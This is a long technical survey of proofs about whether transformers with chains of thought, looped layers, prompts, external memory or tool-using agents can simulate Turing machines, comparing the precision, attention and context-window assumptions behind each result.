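If the number of tokens is a computable function of the input length, generation always ends and the answer is decidable. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that simulating arbitrary Turing machines therefore requires a different definition, in which the number of tokens is unlimited and the transformer generates them until it produces a special token that means "accept". Generation never ends if the simulated machine never halts. With this definition, the transformer can recognise every semi-decidable set. It can't recognise any others as long as each forward pass is computable, because an algorithm could run the transformer and wait for the accept token.

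Merrill and Sabharwal state their simulation theorem only for runs of at most polynomial length. Kolaitis and Sengupta list other proofs that cover unlimited generation. These results set no fixed limit on precision, so they don't directly apply to a transformer whose precision is fixed.

### Reducing the cost

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction generates one token per step, but counting tokens leaves out much of the memory and computation it needs. The context window has to hold the entire run, and every new token requires a search through all the earlier ones. A run of a million steps involves about 500 billion comparisons for each attention head that searches the whole history, even if the machine uses only a thousand squares of tape.

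Li and Wang showed how to avoid this in two papers. In the earlier one, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), the transformer has a fixed number of parameters with a fixed number of bits each, and its window is proportional to s, the number of squares the machine uses. The window works as a queue. Each new token adds a symbol at the back, and the oldest token drops out at the front.

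A queue machine can read only the symbol at the front. To reach a symbol in the middle, it has to move symbols from the front to the back, one at a time. If the Turing machine uses s tape squares, a single step can therefore take about s tokens, and a run of t steps can take about t · s tokens.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this overhead by using many queues of different sizes. Li and Wang split each tape at the head into two stacks and store each stack in several levels of queues, each r times larger than the one before. The symbols closest to the head are in the smallest queues, so simulating most Turing machine steps only requires going through about r symbols. When the first level is full, half of its contents move to the second level. This takes about r² simulation steps, but it happens at most about once every r Turing machine steps,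 so it adds only about r simulation steps per Turing machine step on average. Each further level also adds about r.

In the transformer, each token contains one symbol from every queue, and a separate attention head in some layer reads the front of each queue. The number of queues is therefore the number of heads per layer times the number of layers, which Li and Wang call K. For a machine with k tapes, they prove that each step takes on the order of

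s^(6k/K)

tokens, with a window of s + 1 tokens. For two tapes and a million squares, this expression is 1,000 when K is 24 and about 2 when K is 240. The actual cost in the second case is higher than two tokens per step, because the formula leaves out constant factors and there are now 20 levels, each of which adds to the cost. It is still far below a million.

Each head in this construction looks back a fixed distance, so generating a token takes the same amount of work however long the run has been. Li and Wang see this as evidence that transformers don't need to search the entire context to compute anything a Turing machine can. However, setting these distances requires knowing the memory limit s in advance. Li and Wang leave open whether a constant number of tokens per step would be enough under the same restrictions, and whether training would ever produce such a transformer.

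Other constructions need many more tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison includes a proof by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that uses softmax attention and a fixed set of weights, but the number of tokens it needs grows exponentially with the machine's running time.

### Simulating ordinary programs directly

A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer may take about t² steps on a Turing machine, because the machine's head has to travel along the tape. A transformer that simulates the Turing machine then needs about t² tokens.

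Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, avoid this by simulating the program directly. They use the word RAM, a standard model of an ordinary computer, whose memory consists of w-bit words. The word length w is proportional to log(n + t), which is enough bits to address every memory cell.

Their transformer writes down each change to memory as an address followed by a value. To read an address, it finds the latest entry for that address, just as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer finds the latest symbol written on a square. Because the address is part of the text, the transformer doesn't have to reconstruct it from a series of moves.

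Each instruction takes a number of tokens proportional to w, or to w² if the program uses multiplication or division. Li and colleagues also show that a number proportional to w is the best possible for programs that write a new w-bit word at each step, because each token from a fixed vocabulary can hold only a fixed number of bits.

Sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps on such a computer, with words of about 25 bits. Ignoring constant factors, simulating the computer directly takes about 500 million tokens, while simulating it through a Turing machine could take about 20 trillion.

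This efficiency depends on a change to the transformer. In one version, the model's vectors get wider as the input and the run get longer, so longer problems require more parameters. Two other versions keep the width fixed. One passes vectors instead of tokens from step to step, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which carries information directly from one position to the next.

### Replacing tokens with repeated layers

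Looped transformers can instead carry out more steps before generating a token by repeating a block of layers. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports earlier work showing that looped transformers can simulate a chain of thought if they have extra positions for scratch space. It also proves a separation between chains of thought that keep every token and looped transformers with compressed memory, based on how much each can store.

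Zhou and Lu (2026) combine the two methods in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. They start from Li and Wang's queues and run the transformer's block L times per token, and each run carries out one step of the queue machine. Looping reduces both the number of tokens and the length of the window by a factor of L.

In the paper's example, a machine has a queue of seven symbols, and each token covers L = 3 steps. The symbol at the front of the queue was added six steps earlier, so the transformer can find it two tokens back, in the vectors it stored during the same run of the block. A window of three tokens is therefore enough. The tokens show the machine after steps 6, 9, 12 and so on, while steps 7 and 8 take place between two tokens.

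The total work and the amount of stored information stay the same. Ignoring constant factors, one version of the construction has L = 1,000 for a machine that uses a million squares. It needs a window of about 1,000 tokens and generates about one token per step, but it runs the block about 1,000 times for each token. The stored vectors still hold about a million symbols, most of which don't appear in the window.

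Zhou and Lu conjecture that, in practical models, the length of a chain of thought need not match the number of steps the model has carried out. They did no experiments. Their proof assumes that the input is already in the stored vectors when generation begins, and doesn't count the computation needed to put it there.

The loop count L is fixed before the run starts, so every forward pass still ends after a known number of steps. A simulation that may run forever therefore still needs an unlimited number of tokens.

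## What the proofs assume about precision, attention and context length

A Turing machine can use unlimited memory, so any transformer that simulates one needs some resource that grows with the length of the run. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the layers and weights stay the same, but the context window has to hold the whole run, and each number needs more bits as the text gets longer. In other proofs, different resources grow. Theorists disagree about whether such proofs describe one model or a series of ever larger ones.

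### What grows in each construction

*Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) uses hard attention and numbers of unlimited precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses numbers with few bits and has the transformer evaluate a circuit one gate at a time. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* treats the context window as a queue. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) has the transformer count tokens instead of looking them up, while Brösamle and Eckstein spread the lookup over many layers.

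In the table, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes and s is the number of tape squares it uses. The growth rates leave out constant factors.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Layers and width | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | unlimited | fixed | t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | log t | fixed | t |
| *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* | softmax | fixed | layers fixed, width log t | t log t |
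| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | hard | fixed | fixed | s |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | fixed | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log t | both log t | t |

Pérez and colleagues also changed the attention score to the negative absolute value of the dot product, according to Jiang and colleagues, which makes a matching position easy to find. For example, with query (h, −1) and key (1, k), the dot product h − k keeps rising as k gets smaller, but −|h − k| is highest when k = h. Standard transformers don't take this absolute value, and they use softmax rather than hard attention. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), a later proof with hard attention, acknowledges the difference in attention and lists the unlimited context window as a limitation of current work on Turing completeness.

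The gate-by-gate construction shows that T tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. The vectors have a width proportional to log n, enough to write a position in binary, and each entry needs only a constant number of bits. But the transformer must also encode which gates feed into which. Brösamle and Eckstein note that the position encodings are specific to the problem, so the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the running time. A series of such transformers, like a non-uniform circuit family, could even solve an undecidable problem, but no single transformer in the series does so, because each one evaluates a finite circuit and stops.

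*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* proves that transformers of fixed size and precision with a window proportional to s(n) solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n), as long as the window can hold the input. The queue simulation shows that the transformers can solve all of these problems. They can solve no others because a Turing machine with that much memory can store the tokens in the window and compute the next one from them. If the window grows polynomially with the input, the transformers solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Only the position encoding changes as the window grows, and it follows an explicit formula.

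### Counting instead of looking up

Softmax attention can't easily pick out one token from a very long text, but it computes averages well. Jiang and colleagues therefore simulate counter machines, which are as powerful as Turing machines but have no tape. A counter machine has a finite number of states and a few counters that hold whole numbers. At each step, it tests which counters are zero, changes state and adds a fixed amount to each counter.

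If every generated token names the rule that the machine has just applied, the value of a counter depends only on how often each token occurs:

value = starting value + sum over all rules of (change made by the rule × number of times it occurs).

The order of the tokens doesn't matter, so the transformer never has to find the latest change. For example, a machine can decide whether the number of a's in its input is odd by starting a counter at that number, then subtracting 1 at each step and switching between the states "even" and "odd". After two steps on the input aaa, the text contains three a's and two generated tokens. An attention head that gives every token equal weight computes their shares of the text as 3/5 and 2/5. The difference is positive, so the counter isn't zero. After the third step, both shares are 3/6, so the machine stops in the state "odd".

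In a text of m tokens, the difference between the shares can be as small as 1/m. To detect it reliably at any length, Jiang and colleagues let some units in the feed-forward networks use a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They note that ordinary units can approximate this jump closely enough for any given length.

Some proofs also multiply attention scores by the natural logarithm of the text length n. Suppose one token's score is 2 points higher than each of the others. With ordinary softmax, its weight among 1,000 tokens is e²/(e² + 999), or about 0.7 per cent, and falls towards zero as the text grows. When the scores are multiplied by ln n, its weight is n²/(n² + n − 1), which is about 99.9 per cent for 1,000 tokens and rises with length.

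Jiang and colleagues prove that their counting programs are Turing complete for inputs made of a single repeated letter, or of blocks of different letters in a fixed order, because the counts then determine the whole input. But without position information these programs can't recognise palindromes, which depend on the order of the letters. Relative position encodings remove this limit. Jiang and colleagues choose a set of pairs of positions in advance, independently of the task, and let attention heads raise the scores of tokens whose distance or position fits one of these pairs. The transformer can then count only certain tokens and convert the input into a number that identifies it uniquely.

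A counter machine simulates a Turing machine slowly because it has to store the tape's contents as a number, and a tape with 100 binary symbols can correspond to a number around 2¹⁰⁰. Each step changes a counter by only a fixed amount, so the simulation takes exponentially many tokens.

Surveys give different figures for the precision this construction needs. Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as log precision, while Brösamle and Eckstein say the number of bits grows linearly with the machine's running time t. These figures are compatible if the logarithm is of the generated text's length, because that length is exponential in t and its logarithm is therefore proportional to t.

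### A binary search through the layers

Brösamle and Eckstein's construction does look up the latest write, but without relying on small differences between attention scores. Its vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, and represent positions in binary. With r bits, the transformer can handle text lengths and head positions up to about 2ʳ, so a text of about a million tokens requires 20 bits.

The transformer keeps track of the tape head by writing out the head's position in binary after every r simulated steps. Later tokens copy this position and add the moves made since then, one layer at a time.

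The transformer then finds the latest write on the current square by determining its token number one bit at a time. Suppose that, among tokens 0 to 7, tokens 2 (010 in binary) and 5 (101) wrote on this square. The transformer first checks whether any token that wrote on the square has a number starting with 1, and finds token 5. It then checks for numbers starting with 11 and finds none, so the second bit is 0. Finally, it checks for 101 and finds token 5. Numbering a million tokens takes about 20 bits, so searching them takes about 20 checks, each using a constant number of layers.

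The comparisons in this search involve only small whole numbers. Before any scaling, the best score is therefore at least 1/√d higher than the next one, where d is the number of entries in a key, however long the text is. If the gap is β, replacing hard attention with softmax changes the attention weights by a total of at most

2n · e^(−β).

For a million tokens and keys with 64 entries, multiplying the scores by about 127 brings this below 1/4. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the scores for positions 99 and 100 differ by only about 5 billionths, so the same calculation gives a factor of about 3 billion.

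An additional feed-forward network then maps any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. This removes small errors from softmax and rounding before they build up. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Rounding can break the earlier log-precision constructions at short lengths, even with 32-bit numbers.

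They also tested whether depth or precision matters more in practice by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm for solving Sudokus. Six-layer models did badly on puzzles that required the longest chains of thought, up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This outcome fits their theory better than it fits the log-precision results, although the experiment covers only one task.

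### One model or many?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these theorems don't show that transformers are Turing complete. A Turing machine has one finite set of rules for inputs of every length. A deployed language model likewise has fixed weights, but it also has a fixed context window and fixed precision. They say that a proof that needs a larger window or more precise numbers for longer runs describes a family of models, with different members handling different lengths.

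Cui and colleagues compare this to a classic result about circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in time T(n), then for each input length n there is a circuit with about T(n)² gates that solves it. A single circuit is still not Turing complete, because it accepts inputs of only one length. They say theorems about growing transformers similarly show what resources a task needs, which is useful but different from Turing completeness.

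By the criteria of Cui and colleagues, all the constructions in the table describe families. Even the queue construction, which uses a fixed number of bits, needs a longer window when the machine uses more tape. They also measure precision by the bits used for a whole token rather than for one number, so wider vectors count as higher precision.

Kolaitis and Sengupta, by contrast, do not treat text length as a parameter of a transformer, because the same transformer can process texts of any length, just as a finite automaton can. They acknowledge that real models have a maximum length, but regard ignoring it as a useful abstraction.

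This convention is reasonable for the context window. The attention formula works with any number of tokens, and as long as the weights and position encodings stay the same, a longer text doesn't require a new model, just as a longer tape doesn't require a new Turing machine. Circuits, by contrast, differ for each input length. The analogy with an automaton is weaker for precision, because a finite automaton has the same states for every input, while Kolaitis and Sengupta allow the number of bits, and even the width, to depend on the input's length.

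Pérez and colleagues define a single transformer with fixed weights and exact arithmetic, but no computer with fixed-size numbers can run it on arbitrarily long texts. Even with exact arithmetic, Brösamle and Eckstein's construction is a family of transformers, because the number of layers depends on a time limit chosen in advance.

The difference matters for undecidability. If a transformer can simulate a machine for at most a million steps, running the machine for that long settles whether it halts within the limit. A memory limit of s squares has a similar effect, because a machine that never leaves those squares must eventually halt or repeat a configuration. Proving that questions about generated text are undecidable requires a model that keeps simulating correctly for as long as the machine runs, either a single model or one built mechanically for each machine. The constructions by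 Pérez and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues provide this, but only with an unlimited window and unlimited precision.

### Limits on a single softmax transformer

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask what a single transformer can do with fixed weights and an unlimited context window. They require it to give the same final answer as a Turing machine on every input for which the machine halts. The chain of thought can be any length and doesn't have to follow the machine's steps.

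The first theorem assumes fixed precision, meaning that every number has q decimal places and anything above 10^q counts as infinite. The model uses rotary position encodings, a common method that makes attention scores depend on sines and cosines of the distance between tokens. At fixed precision, these sines and cosines repeat after some number of tokens, C.

The sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. In a long enough sum, C more copies of "+1" only add tokens whose vectors and position values already occur many times. If an attention head gives these tokens a weight of zero, they have no effect. Otherwise, so many tokens have positive weights that the softmax denominator counts as infinite with or without the extra copies, and dividing by it makes all the weights zero. The model therefore generates the same next token for both sums. The same argument applies after each token,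 so the model generates the same chain of thought and the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the sums.

The theorem applies to any machine that gives a different output for each number of times some part of the input is repeated. With three decimal places and 32 layers, the proof may need about 200 billion repetitions, so it doesn't show that models fail on texts of ordinary length. The proof also depends on treating overflow as infinity.

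For unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues prove a bound on how much one token can matter. In a text of n tokens, changing any token except the last changes the final scores by at most

C_F · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C_F is a constant that depends on the transformer. The reason is that the weights are fixed and the vectors and attention scores stay within fixed limits, so at position j no single earlier token can get more than a constant divided by j of the attention. After one layer, the change at position j is therefore at most proportional to 1/j. The next layer averages these changes, and since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j is about ln j, the result is proportional to (ln j)/j. Each further layer adds another factor of ln j.

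Hahn's similar bound has no logarithms because every position in his model can attend to the whole input. In Qiao and colleagues' model, early positions can attend to only a few tokens, so a change near the beginning has a larger effect. They construct transformers that reach their bound up to a constant factor, so the logarithms are necessary.

The bound always approaches zero eventually, but for a 32-layer model, (ln n)³¹/n increases until n is about 29 trillion. The theorem therefore gives little information about how sensitive a large model is to a single token at the lengths people use.

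### Vanishing confidence and random training

In many tasks, changing a single token can change the correct answer. Changing one digit in a long sum, for example, changes the result, so the transformer must at some point generate different tokens for the two versions. Up to that point the generated texts are identical, so the complete texts differ only in that one input digit. If the input is long enough, the next-token scores are then almost the same for both versions, even though a different token must score highest in each. In at least one version, the highest-scoring token can therefore be only slightly ahead.

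Qiao and colleagues say that a transformer answers with confidence c if, at every step, the score of the token it chooses is more than c above the next highest. They prove that no fixed transformer can answer correctly with any fixed positive confidence on all inputs if there are infinitely many inputs for which changing at most about C · n^α tokens changes the output, for some constants C > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1. Sums satisfy this condition with α = 0. A longer chain of thought doesn't help, because the chains for the original and changed inputs are identical until the model generates a different token for one of them.

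Like Hahn's bound, this result doesn't rule out correct answers from greedy decoding without a required margin. For that case, Qiao and colleagues prove that a transformer trained by a random procedure has probability zero of being correct on every input. They make three assumptions:

1. The task is sensitive in the sense above.
2. The trained weights have a continuous probability distribution (strictly, an absolutely continuous one), so that no small set of special values has a positive probability.
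3. For each input, the model may use only chains of thought from a limited set. For sums, the size of this set has to grow more slowly than √n / (ln n)^((L−1)/2), where L is again the number of layers.

The proof considers the output biases, constants added to the tokens' scores. If two nearly identical inputs require different tokens, the difference between two of these biases must lie in a very narrow range. This range narrows as the inputs get longer, and the limited number of possible chains doesn't provide enough ranges to make up for it. The probability that the biases satisfy the conditions at every length is therefore zero.

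The third assumption is restrictive for a model that reasons in ordinary language, though Qiao and colleagues call all three reasonable. A model that can choose between two wordings at each of ten points already has 1,024 possible chains, more than √n for an input of a million tokens. The second assumption doesn't strictly hold on a real computer, where weights have finitely many possible values, although the theorem about fixed precision may apply there instead. Probability zero refers to being right on every input of every length, so a model counts as a failure even if it makes its first mistake on a text longer than anyone will ever write.

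Jiang and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about learning. They prove that, for any problem their counting programs can solve, an idealised training procedure finds a transformer that is correct at all lengths if the training examples are long enough. This procedure favours simple transformers whose weights have finitely many bits, whereas the result by Qiao and colleagues requires a continuous distribution. Neither describes how developers train language models.

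### Why the positive and negative results can both be true

Qiao and colleagues describe most earlier constructions, including those by Pérez and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, as working only for inputs up to a given length, but Jiang and colleagues use the same weights for every length. Brösamle and Eckstein say theirs is the only proof they know of that a truly uniform softmax transformer is Turing complete. The results are compatible because they concern different transformers.

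Hard attention can give its full weight to one token in a text of any length, so the bound on sensitivity doesn't apply to the constructions by Pérez and colleagues or Merrill and Sabharwal. Merrill and Sabharwal also use layer normalisation to turn the shrinking vector (h/m, 1/m) into one of constant length, while the layers that Qiao and colleagues define have no normalisation. In the construction by Jiang and colleagues, the factor of ln n lets attention scores grow without limit, and the step function turns even a tiny difference into a jump from 0 to 1. Brösamle and Eckstein add layers and scale up the attention scores for longer runs. The queue construction uses hard attention and changes its position encoding with the window size.

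Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a single softmax transformer of the kind they study is Turing complete if it has unlimited precision and none of the other restrictions. Their theorems don't rule out a transformer with carefully chosen weights that relies on greedy decoding and ever smaller differences between scores. Such a transformer would still need exact arithmetic and an unlimited window, so the answer wouldn't settle what a deployed model can do once its text no longer fits in its window.

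## What one fixed model can compute with prompts, windows and external memory

Most constructions so far build a separate transformer for each Turing machine. A deployed language model has one set of weights, and users change what it does by changing its input text. Theorists have shown in two ways that a model with fixed weights can be universal. One approach puts the program in the prompt and assumes the whole run fits in the context window. The other keeps the window fixed and uses text outside it as the tape.

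### The program in the prompt

*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, which can have any length. Earlier results already imply that such a transformer exists, because one could apply the method of Pérez and colleagues to a universal Turing machine. The new proof gives a simpler, explicit construction and works out the computational resources it needs.

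Turing machines can have any number of states and tapes, but the transformer has a finite vocabulary. The construction therefore writes every program as a numbered list of simple instructions for two tapes whose squares hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move a head one square, write a symbol, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current square holds a certain symbol. The prompt gives each jump's distance by repeating a "forward" or "back" token, so 23 different tokens are enough for programs of any length.

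For example, this program adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s:

| Number | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | move right | right |
| 1 | if the square holds 1, jump to 0 | if-1, back, end |
| 2 | write 1 | write-1 |
| 3 | halt | halt |

If the tape holds 11 and the head starts on the left, the transformer generates "right, yes, back, end, right, no, write-1, halt". The "yes" means that the condition for the jump held, and the transformer then copies out the jump. It can use the prompt and the tokens generated so far to work out which instruction comes next and what the current square holds. It uses layer normalisation to compare running totals of moves, as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does.

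The input is also encoded as a record of steps, as if an earlier program had written it onto the first tape and then jumped back to instruction 0. The encoding uses two squares per bit so that the machine can tell a 0 from a blank. The input 01 becomes 24 tokens.

If a two-tape machine takes t steps, the transformer generates a number of tokens proportional to t. For machines with more tapes, the number is proportional to t log t, which is only slightly more than a transformer built for that one machine would need. But the constant factor depends on the program. A two-tape machine with K states, not counting the halting state, becomes a list of 27K + 1 instructions, and a jump from one end of the list to the other takes about 27K tokens. With 100 states, a single step can take about 2,700 tokens.

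The transformer itself has to carry out the program, because a finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs, and encoding the input and reading off the answer take only linear time, which is too little for many computable functions. But the transformer relies on the same assumptions about attention, precision and window length as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, so Cui and colleagues count it as a family of models too. Its weights are also constructed rather than learned, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained model would follow such prompts correctly.

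### A trained model with an external memory

A model with a fixed window can read only finitely many texts. It is therefore no more powerful than a finite automaton under deterministic decoding, unless something outside the window stores information. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected a trained Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory that stores strings under names. A short program fetches the next prompt from the memory, inserts the stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The program then searches the model's answer for instructions to store or change a value, carries them out and starts again.

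This system simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which begins with worked examples. Fourteen of the 15 prompts then give one action and a second action to take instead if the current symbol is 1. The model has to repeat the correct action, which specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which prompt to fetch next.

One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 cases rather than 30. Schuurmans tested all of them at temperature zero, which makes the model decode greedily, and the model answered every one correctly. A run of any length consists only of these 29 cases, so if decoding is deterministic, the simulation never makes a mistake.

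He nevertheless describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, the prompts had to be terse, and he could not get reliable answers to conditions with an "else" branch. Another universal machine has only six states but four symbols, so each state needs three conditions. He had to add states to make it work.

The experiment shows that a language model can act as the control unit of a universal computer without any change to its weights. But the model's task is so simple that a lookup table with 29 entries could replace it. The surrounding software stores the tape, retrieves symbols and tracks the head's position.

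### Text as a queue

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) acknowledge that this software weakens the earlier result, and they replace the external memory with the text itself, which can be much longer than the window. The model reads the tokens in the window, and the software adds the model's output to the end of the text and moves the window forward by one token. The text from the start of the window onwards therefore works as a queue. The model reads only the front of this queue, whereas in Li and Wang's construction the window holds all of it.

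Systems of this kind are called Lag systems, and the logician Hao Wang proved in 1963 that they are universal. Schuurmans and colleagues give a more direct proof that needs a window of only two tokens. Each rule maps a pair of tokens to an output. Most rules copy the first token of the pair, so the tape's contents move round the queue unchanged. One token also marks the position of the tape head.

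Suppose the queue contains a, b, c and d, and the mark, shown as a star, is on c. Moving the head to the left takes three steps:

| Window | Output | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a b | a | b c* d a |
| b c* | b* | c* d a b* |
| c* d | c | d a b* c |

When the model copies b, its window also contains the marked c, so the model can move the mark to b. Moving the head to the right is much harder, because information can pass directly only from a token to the one on its left. By the time the model copies d, the marked c has left the window, which now contains only d and the token after it.

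To move right, the system therefore has to send marks all the way round the queue. Schuurmans and colleagues use a fast mark and a slow mark, which they compare to the second hand and minute hand of a clock. The slow mark moves one place to the left each time the fast mark completes a circuit. It eventually reaches the token just to the right of where the head started, and the system can then place the head there. For a queue of n tokens, this takes

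n(n − 1)² + n + 1

steps. With 100 tokens, one move to the right takes 980,201 steps, while simulating a machine step to the left takes 200.

Whether the system is fully universal depends on how many tokens the model can output per step. Each step removes one token from the front of the queue. If the model always adds one token at the end, the queue never gets longer than the input, so the system can simulate only machines whose memory is proportional to the input's length. Allowing some rules to output two tokens removes this limit. When the head reaches the marker at the end of the used tape, the model outputs a blank square followed by the marker, so the queue grows by one token and the simulated machine gets more tape whenever it needs it.

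The method turns the same 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a single system prompt for the commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that the model applied every rule correctly under greedy decoding. They conclude that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

The test covers far more cases than the earlier 29, and the software no longer has to interpret the model's answers. But chat systems add each token directly after the text the model has just read, whereas this software adds it at the far end of a queue. The software also needs the model to generate a hidden stop symbol to determine whether a step's output is one symbol or two. Even this version of the result therefore depends on both the model and its decoding software.

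### What happens to text that no longer fits

Cui and colleagues ask how the treatment of old text affects what a fixed model can compute. Their systems have fixed weights, a fixed window and fixed precision, and a context manager decides which tokens enter the window. A manager that could run any algorithm would make the question trivial. For their own proofs, they therefore allow it only constant extra memory, apart from the text it stores, and simple operations such as adding and removing tokens. Together with the two earlier papers, this gives the following results:

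| Context manager | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | At most regular languages |
| Reads the front of a queue and adds one token per step | Everything computable with memory proportional to the input |
| Reads the front of a queue and adds one or two tokens per step | Everything a Turing machine can compute |
| Reads and writes an external memory | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

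With summaries, the system keeps only as much of the text read so far as fits in the window. A Turing machine with constant memory can therefore simulate it by reading the input once from left to right, and such a machine can recognise only regular languages. It can't recognise the language of palindromes, for example, because it would have to store a first half of any length. There are infinitely many possible first halves but only finitely many possible window contents, so two different first halves must leave the same text in the window, and the system then treats them identically.

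This limit has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token summaries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It also applies only if the model cannot retrieve the discarded text.

For the second row, a Turing machine can store the queue, which never grows, and compute each new token without using more space. The converse uses the two-token windows of Schuurmans and colleagues. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer can implement any rule that turns a pair of tokens into one token, so some fixed transformer with a window of two can compute anything that can be computed in linear memory. They don't prove the same for rules that output two tokens. For the last two rows, they rely on the two earlier papers, and they note that the 2023 paper tests a trained model but doesn't construct a transformer that carries out the steps.

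Coding agents, which use a language model to write and change software, combine several of these methods. Cui and colleagues point to commands in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI that replace earlier parts of a session with a shorter summary. If summaries were its only memory, such an agent would be limited to regular languages, however good its model was. But coding agents can also save notes in files and reread them, which gives them an external memory. The summary can then leave out details, as long as the model can still find them.

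These agents can also run code. Cui and colleagues observe that a tool that executes Python programs makes the whole system Turing complete regardless of the model, because the tool can do all the computing. A coding agent with unlimited storage is therefore Turing complete, but we cannot infer anything about its model from this.

### Agents with simple tools

Qiao and colleagues prove that much weaker tools are enough. Their agent has a memory and two transformers, one that makes decisions and one that carries out steps. Four tools connect these parts. They check whether to stop, prepare the next step's input, update the memory and extract the final answer. Each tool runs in linear time and is the same for every Turing machine.

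To simulate a machine, the decision transformer first checks whether the memory contains the halting state. If it doesn't, the other transformer applies the machine's rules for one step, and a tool writes the result to memory. For a machine that halts after t steps, the agent needs at most t + 1 of these checks. The number of layers is constant, and the width and precision depend on the machine's states and symbols but not on the input length. If the simulated machine is universal, a single agent can run every program.

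This contrasts with their theorem that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length. In their definition, the decision transformer reads the whole memory each time, and the memory grows during the run. The agent therefore works with fixed precision but not with a fixed window, so it doesn't fit the setting of Cui and colleagues.

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether the same division of labour helps trained models, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators each. In the single-model condition, the model received the whole expression and had to answer in one response, which could include written reasoning. In the agent condition, the model chose which operator to evaluate next. A tool extracted that operator and its two numbers, the model computed the result in a separate call, and another tool put the result back into the expression.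 This continued until only one number was left. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback on errors.

The agents' advantage grew with the length of the expression. At 30 operators, their accuracy was higher than the single model's by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

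For GLM-4.5-Air, they also counted the types of error over all 1,300 expressions:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Cut-off or wrongly formatted answers | 11 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from calculating incorrectly. The agent made far fewer mathematical errors but often failed to follow the required format.

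The experiment supports the practical idea behind the theorem but doesn't test Turing completeness, which concerns inputs of unlimited length. The agent also gets many more model calls in the comparison, about 60 for an expression with 30 operators. None of these models needs to do such arithmetic itself if it can write and run a short program.

### Errors over many steps

Turing completeness requires every step of a simulation to be correct, while a trained model usually makes some mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability 99.9 per cent and errors are independent, the probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is

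0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For 10,000 steps, the chance of an error-free run is about 1 in 22,000. Inefficient simulations lower the chance further. In the queue system, even with one error per million steps, a single move to the right in a queue of 100 tokens would succeed only about 38 per cent of the time.

This calculation doesn't apply directly to the two tests of universal machines. In those tests, the model receives only a finite set of inputs, and under deterministic decoding it always gives the same answer to the same input. A rule that passes the test once will therefore work in every later step. In most long tasks, the model keeps receiving untested inputs, so a high success rate on a sample doesn't rule out later errors.

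Errors within one long text may not be independent either. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) measured how accuracy depends on length in eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list and applying a sequence of linear formulas. The tests used about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could generate a chain of thought before answering. The assumption that every output token has the same independent chance of being wrong did not fit the results well.

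They propose a different explanation. At each step of such a task, attention has to pick out a few tokens and ignore many similar ones. If the attention weights are slightly off, the small errors from all these tokens can add up in the same direction. The total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the model generates a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. With some further assumptions, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

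a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, the same integral stopped at its second argument. The parameter r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of different directions in which the model can go wrong. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

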